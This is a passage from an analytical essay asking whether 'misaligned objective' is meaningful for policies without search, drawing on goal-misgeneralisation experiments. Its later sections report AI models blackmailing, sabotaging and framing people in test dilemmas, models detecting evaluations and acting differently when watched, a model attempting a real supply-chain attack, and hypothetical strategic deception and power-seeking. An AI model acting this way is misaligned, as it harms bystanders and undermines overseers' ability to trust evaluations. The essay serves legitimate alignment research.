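A failure counts as competent only if the policy achieved the rival goal in training. With swapped controls, the table avoids red perfectly, and an observer who could add goals afterwards would call this a competent failure too. In a more realistic case, Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. One could say that it competently pursued the goal of being near the top, but it had shown no sign of that goal in training. By contrast, it followed its partner both in training and with the anti-expert.

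Breakdown can be as bad as competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. This seems right in general, and the agent stuck at the top of the map lost much less than the one that followed the anti-expert. But the red-door policy misses the door every time when its controls are swapped, just as it does in the corridor with the red box.

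Published experiments have used parts of this test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that their misgeneralising agents got high returns on ordinary levels and high returns for the rival goal on levels that separate the goals. Brown and Young recorded how often an agent reached neither object within 200 steps, to avoid mistaking wandering for a preference. Langosco and colleagues tried their formal definition on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of agency to a policy that went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere.

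Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small model to answer multiple-choice questions labeled A or B. About half the time it behaved like a policy that answers only under A, and otherwise like one that answers only under B. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions with label A. Its accuracy under A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while its accuracy under B fell from 0.40 to 0 because it refused to answer. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. It is hard to name any goal that the model pursues by refusing under B. The most natural description is Barnett's switch statement, in which the label determines which routine runs.

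## Is "misaligned objective" still well defined?

When a switch statement describes a failure better than any goal does, it is unclear what someone adds by saying that the policy has a misaligned objective. A sceptic can argue that this statement has no definite meaning for any policy without search:

1. To call a policy's objective misaligned is to say that it conflicts with another objective, either the intended one or the training objective.
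2. A policy with no internal objective has only the objective that a method of attribution returns.
3. What the method returns depends on the observer's choice of reward class, behaviour model and range of environments.
4. So there is no single fact about the policy's objective to compare with the intended one.

Let $A(\pi;\mathcal R,m,E)$ be the objective that a method assigns to policy $\pi$, given a reward class $\mathcal R$, a behaviour model $m$ and a set of environments $E$. The phrase "the objective of $\pi$" specifies only $\pi$ and leaves the other three inputs open. Rajcic and Søgaard come closest to defending the argument, since they hold that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure".

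### How good the premises are

Defining misalignment as a comparison between two objectives fits the phrase "misaligned objective", but people often use the phrase more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on risks including AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. One expert objected that the harm comes from human values imprinted in the model, not from goals of its own. Another counted any action outside human intentions that could cause harm as "pursuing a goal". The second expert is comparing an action with an intention, so the sceptic's argument doesn't affect that usage.

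The intended objective can be vague too. If a designer has only ever seen red doors, "reach the door" may not determine what the agent should do about a blue one. But unlike the red-door table, the designer can answer that question when it comes up.

On Millikan's account, a policy without search can have an objective that is more than an observer's attribution, because what training selected the table for is a fact about the past. A network might also contain a stored item that directs behaviour across many tasks, which would be an internal objective in an extended sense. The red-door policy has no such item. Its history makes the door its objective, but it walks away from the door when the door is blue and the red box is at the other end. If an objective has to be a property of the frozen policy that predicts what it does, the sceptic is right about this case.

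The sceptic is also right that the attributed objective varies. Earlier choices of $\mathcal R$, $m$ and $E$ gave the red-door policy several different objectives, and one choice gave it none. But the verdict on whether the policy is misaligned varies less than the objective. "Reach something red" and "follow the table" are different objectives, but both lead the agent away from a blue door when a red box is opposite.

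The conclusion also needs an unlisted assumption, that no choice of $\mathcal R$, $m$ and $E$ is better than any other. Someone about to install the agent in a building with blue doors and red boxes has a good reason to include such corridors in $E$. But if we ask what the table's goal *really* is, with no use in mind, we have no such reason, and I think the sceptic is right in that case.

### Four ways to reply

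The simplest reply is to state the three choices as part of the claim. For example, if we assume rewards for outcomes, a competent agent, and corridors where the red box stands opposite a blue door, this policy's objective is to reach red, which conflicts with reaching the door. This claim is definite and checkable, and people who make different choices no longer contradict each other.

Someone may choose the environments or rival goals to get the verdict they want. A developer can report that "reach the door" fits perfectly by including only training corridors, and a critic can keep adding environments until it fails. Stating the choices before testing prevents the worst abuses, as does requiring that the policy already achieved any rival goal in training.

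A more cautious reply is to call a policy misaligned only if *every* admissible objective conflicts with the intended one. Philosophers treat vague words such as "bald" in a similar way, counting someone as definitely bald only if they are bald wherever one reasonably draws the line. The test needs a definition of conflict. Let $V_G(\pi')$ be how well a policy $\pi'$ achieves the intended goal $G$ in deployment, and let $\mathrm{Opt}(R)$ be the policies that are optimal for objective $R$. Then $R$ conflicts with $G$ if

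$$\max_{\pi'\in\mathrm{Opt}(R)}V_G(\pi')\;<\;\max_{\pi'}V_G(\pi').$$

Suppose the blue door and the red box are always at opposite ends. Of the four possible tables, the one that steps away from red always finds the door and the one that steps towards red never does. "Reach red" therefore conflicts with "reach the door", and so does the trivial reward $R_\pi$, for which only the existing table is optimal. If the positions of the door and the box are independent, no table finds the door more than half the time, and the red-seeking table does as well as any other. "Reach red" then conflicts with the intended goal only if the observer also chooses to include policies that can see the door in the comparison.

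Two awkward objectives remain. The first, indifference to everything, fits any policy and conflicts with nothing, but an observer can exclude it by requiring objectives to predict behaviour better than chance. The second is to reach the door while believing that red things are doors. It predicts every step in corridors with normal controls, and its goal is exactly the intended one. If it is admissible, the red-door policy is not definitely misaligned. An observer could argue for excluding it because nothing in the table could hold the belief separately from the goal, so no further information could correct the belief. But the sceptic will point out that the observer is still making a choice, now about which descriptions to allow.

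Someone who wants to avoid a false accusation can reasonably require that every admissible objective conflict with the intended one before calling a policy misaligned. An engineer deciding whether to use the policy needs to know that *no* admissible objective conflicts with the intended one. Many large networks will meet neither condition, because nobody has observed them in most of the situations they will encounter.

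We can also attribute the objective to the training process instead of the policy, as Kenton and colleagues do. For the red-door policy, the process's objective is the door, and the process is aligned. "Misaligned" could then only describe a reward the designers wrote badly, and the policy's walk to the red box would be an accident.

Attributing the objective to the training process works best when training has one objective. Language models go through several stages with different losses, and the earlier stages can affect what the later ones teach. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, which describes how a model should behave, before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the spec in those documents. The attribution therefore has to include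 all the stages, and it is not obvious what single objective they share.

The last reply is to stop attributing objectives and instead describe harmful behaviour outside the training distribution. "When the door is blue and a red box stands at the other end, the agent walks to the box" is true on every account of objectives, including the sceptic's. Whether the behaviour is harmful depends on what is in the box. But such a description doesn't distinguish the red box case from the swapped controls case, since the agent misses the door in both, and it doesn't predict what the agent will do in a corridor that nobody has tried.

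A list of harmful acts can also miss a pattern made up of individually harmless acts. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that someone suspects of influencing users' preferences, without a clear idea of the direction. No single recommendation need be harmful, so the list would probably be empty, but searching over a class of possible objectives might reveal the influence.

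The table applies the replies, and the accounts of goals behind them, to the red-door policy. The controls work normally unless a row mentions them. The blue door and the red box are at opposite ends.

| Account | Objective assigned | Bearer | Misaligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal objective | None | None | No, there is nothing to compare |
| Behavioural objective, with all three choices fixed | Reach something red | The frozen table | Yes |
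| Inverse reinforcement learning, rewards for steps | Follow the table | The frozen table | Yes, but this only restates that it misses the door |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, rewards for places, swapped controls included | Indifference | The frozen table | No |
| Agents against devices, assuming few errors | Reach something red | The table as the observer describes it | Yes, so far as it counts as an agent |
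| Maximum entropy goal-directedness, signed | "Reach red" and "avoid the door" tie | The table in this mix of corridors | Yes |
| Causal definition | Reach the door | The training process | No |
| Selected function | Reach the door | The table, through its history | No, it malfunctions |
| Every admissible objective | Several | The frozen table | Yes if mistaken beliefs are inadmissible, otherwise undecided |
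| Harmful behaviour only | None | None | The question doesn't arise |

Accounts that imply "yes" and accounts that imply "no" don't differ on any step the agent takes or on how to repair it. The agent needs a sensor that detects doors and a training set in which doors are not always red. An engineer can see this from the table's two rows without deciding what goal the agent has.

### Predicting an optimiser from its behaviour

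People mostly attribute an objective to a large policy to predict what will happen in an environment they haven't tested. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far such prediction can succeed in a favourable case. Their agent has a world model and always takes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. In the main results, the observer can't see the world model but knows the utility, written $Y$ and scaled from 0 to 1, and the results of every decision in the training environment.

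The main assumption is grounding. Let $\mathcal M$ be the real environment and $\widehat{\mathcal M}$ the agent's model of it. Both are structural causal models, sets of equations that determine what happens when someone intervenes on a variable. The agent is grounded if

$$P^{\widehat{\mathcal M}_d}(V)=P^{\mathcal M_d}(V)\quad\text{for every decision } d,$$

where $V$ stands for all the variables together. In other words, the agent is right about the effects of each of its decisions in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues think this may be reasonable for an agent that learned there by reinforcement learning. The agent may still be wrong about what would happen if someone changed the environment.

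Now someone fixes some variables $Z$ at the value $z$. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision. Theorem 1 gives the exact condition. Take the training cases in which the agent made decision $d$. Let $p_d$ be the share of them in which the agent observed context $c$ and $Z$ had the value $z$, let $y_d$ be the average utility in that share, and let $w_d$ be the share in which $Z$ had some other value. The agent is weakly predictable in context $c$ if and only if there are two decisions $d$ and $d^*$ for which

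$$\frac{p_d\,y_d}{p_d+w_d}>\frac{p_{d^*}\,y_{d^*}+w_{d^*}}{p_{d^*}+w_{d^*}}.$$

The first fraction is the lowest utility the agent could expect from $d$, and the second is the highest it could expect from $d^*$. If the first is larger than the second, a grounded agent won't choose $d^*$. The uncertainty comes from the cases that $w_d$ and $w_{d^*}$ count, because the data don't determine what the agent believes would have happened in those cases if $Z$ had been $z$.

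Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients had a blood pressure at the level $Z=1$. Treatment 1 cured all of these patients, and treatment 0 cured half. The hospital then wants to use the AI on patients who take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. Treatment 1 looks better, but the other 60% might respond differently.

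If treatment 1 helps none of that 60% and treatment 0 helps all of them, treatment 1 succeeds with probability 0.4 and treatment 0 with probability $0.2+0.6=0.8$, so the advantage the AI assigns to treatment 1 could be as low as −0.4. In the opposite case, treatment 1 succeeds with probability 1 and treatment 0 with probability 0.2, so the advantage it assigns to treatment 0 could be as low as −0.8. Both bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that agree on all the training data but recommend different treatments for the new patients.

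If the success rates at $Z=1$ stayed the same but a share $q$ of the training patients had that blood pressure, the worst-case advantage of treatment 1 would be $q-(q/2+1-q)=1.5q-1$. This is positive when $q$ exceeds two thirds, and the observer can then rule out treatment 0. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can never rule out any decision if the agent learns that something about $Z$ has changed but not what.

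They also consider an agent that has learned a proxy $Y^*$ in place of the utility that the observer measures. If at least 90% of patients who are well by the hospital's measure are also well by the AI's standard, the two bounds fall to −0.64 and −0.82. Without any assumption linking the two standards, both bounds are −1, the lowest possible value, and the training behaviour gives no information about the new patients. So even for an agent that does optimise, calling its objective misaligned predicts little unless one can also say how that objective relates to the intended one.

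The guarantee does not apply to a policy that does not optimise under a world model. For example, a lookup table might have one column for blood pressure and another for other medicines, with the second always blank in training. The table gives treatment 1 in every row that training used, but the rows for patients on other medicines still hold their starting value, treatment 0. If 90% of the training patients had the right blood pressure, Theorem 1 would rule out treatment 0 for a grounded optimiser, but the table still gives it to patients on other medicines despite a perfect record in training.

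Bellot and colleagues stress that the world model is only a mathematical representation of an agent's decisions, not a description of how the agent works inside. A policy therefore qualifies, with or without search, if its choices match the best decisions under one world model both before and after the change. Training behaviour shows only whether they match before the change, but the observer wanted to predict what the policy does after it.

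For the red-door policy, the theorem is less useful than the table. Swapped controls never occurred in training, so each command's worst case is 0 and its best case is 1. The theorem therefore rules out nothing, even if the agent is an optimiser that knows about the swap, whereas the table's two rows give the command the agent will issue.

### The same model in different contexts

The sceptic's point about the range of environments also applies to language models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. They then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts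 also contained good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

However, training on such test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. An observer who used only the dilemmas would conclude that the model's objective had changed, and would disagree with an observer who used only the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

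A change as small as giving the AI in the story a name other than Claude made Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave significantly more often. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then detaches from the character shaped by safety training and falls back on expectations about AIs from its earlier training text, many of them drawn from science fiction. The name acts like the label that determined whether Barzdukas and colleagues' model answered or refused. A single objective could still cover all the contexts, but it would have to mention the AI's name.

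Training on conversations in which Claude advises a *user* about an ethical dilemma reduced the misbehaviour as much as training on test-like dilemmas did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on an automated assessment. "It avoids unethical means" is a better attribution for this model than for the one trained on test-like dilemmas, because it holds in more situations that training did not cover.

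Tests themselves may be one of the contexts. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

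A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. A better measure would be what cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Anthropic examined the model's internal activations during its own audits and, in 43% of transcripts, connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the behaviour, or in which direction. Until someone measures that, an objective inferred from tests can be attributed to the model only in situations that look like tests.

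The opposite mistake also occurs. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against real people who had no part in the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An observer who inferred its objective from its answers would therefore reach a different conclusion from one who inferred it from its actions.

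These language models can compare options in writing, so they are not clear examples of policies without search. But the evidence is about attributing objectives from behaviour, and the result depends on which contexts the observer samples, whether or not the model searches.

### What follows from "it has goal G"

Suppose an observer has fixed the three choices and found that "reach red" describes the policy well. Some of the conclusions usually drawn from such an attribution rely on facts about planners that the attribution doesn't establish.

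An attributed objective can still predict what the policy will do in similar situations. The observer tested this kind of prediction, and Brown and Young found that it can work well even for small networks. The situations must also be similar in what the actions do, because the prediction fails when the controls are swapped.

Even if a fixed policy has a goal, it may not find new means to that goal. Suppose a gate blocks the corridor and a button beside it opens the gate. If the red-door twin has a correct model of the button and can look two steps ahead, it will press the button because that leads to the red thing. The table has no action for pressing buttons, and if someone added one, no row would select it. Someone who rejects the causal definition can still say that a fixed policy has a goal, but can't also assume that the policy will adapt.

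The same gap appears in arguments about resources. Kenton and colleagues mention the worry that agents with many different goals may all acquire resources and protect themselves, because both help with almost any goal. A planner pursues resources because its search finds that they would help it reach G. A policy without search has no mechanism for choosing an action on those grounds. The agent in Keys and Chests did hoard keys, but it had learned to do so in mazes where keys were scarce, and the hoarding was not part of a plan.

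*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses the same game to argue that known cases of goal misgeneralisation fall far short of what catastrophe would require. It says that many of them involve very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. The first point is fair, but the second is less reassuring after the Mythos 5 investigation, because a model that can explain why an action is wrong may still take it.

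Strategic deception requires even more. A planner that seeks G and expects its developers to retrain it if they notice might behave well until they stop watching. For this reason, Arghal and colleagues warn that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable. A policy without search could also behave well only in tests, if training rewarded good behaviour when signs of a test were present and something else when they were absent. It would work like the lamp table, with a sign of testing in place of the lamp. It would mislead an evaluator just as badly, but we would have no reason to expect it to respond to a new kind of oversight that looked nothing like the old.

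Those who worry about capable policies reply that this distinction will not matter for long. Training on enough varied tasks rewards finding new means, gathering useful resources and overcoming obstacles, so a sufficiently capable policy will do all of this however it works inside. A policy with more general competence is also less like a table with missing rows. The theorem that general agents contain world models gives some support to this view. So does a result, cited by Bellot and colleagues, that behaviour satisfying certain axioms of rationality can be formally described in terms of a causal world model.

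Dangerous behaviour can be trained in without anyone deliberately rewarding it. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about why Claude blackmailed people, the model had learned the pattern from stories about AIs and fell back on it where it had little safety training. Human writing contains a great deal of scheming, so "unless it was trained in" is a much larger exception for a language model than for the red-door table.

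This reply seems right about highly capable systems, but the breadth of their training and competence supports it, and attributing a goal to them adds little support. Two policies can both have "reach red" as their best-fitting objective while only one will open a gate to get there. To find out which, an evaluator can give each frozen policy obstacles and tools that were absent from its training and see whether it uses the tools to get past the obstacles.
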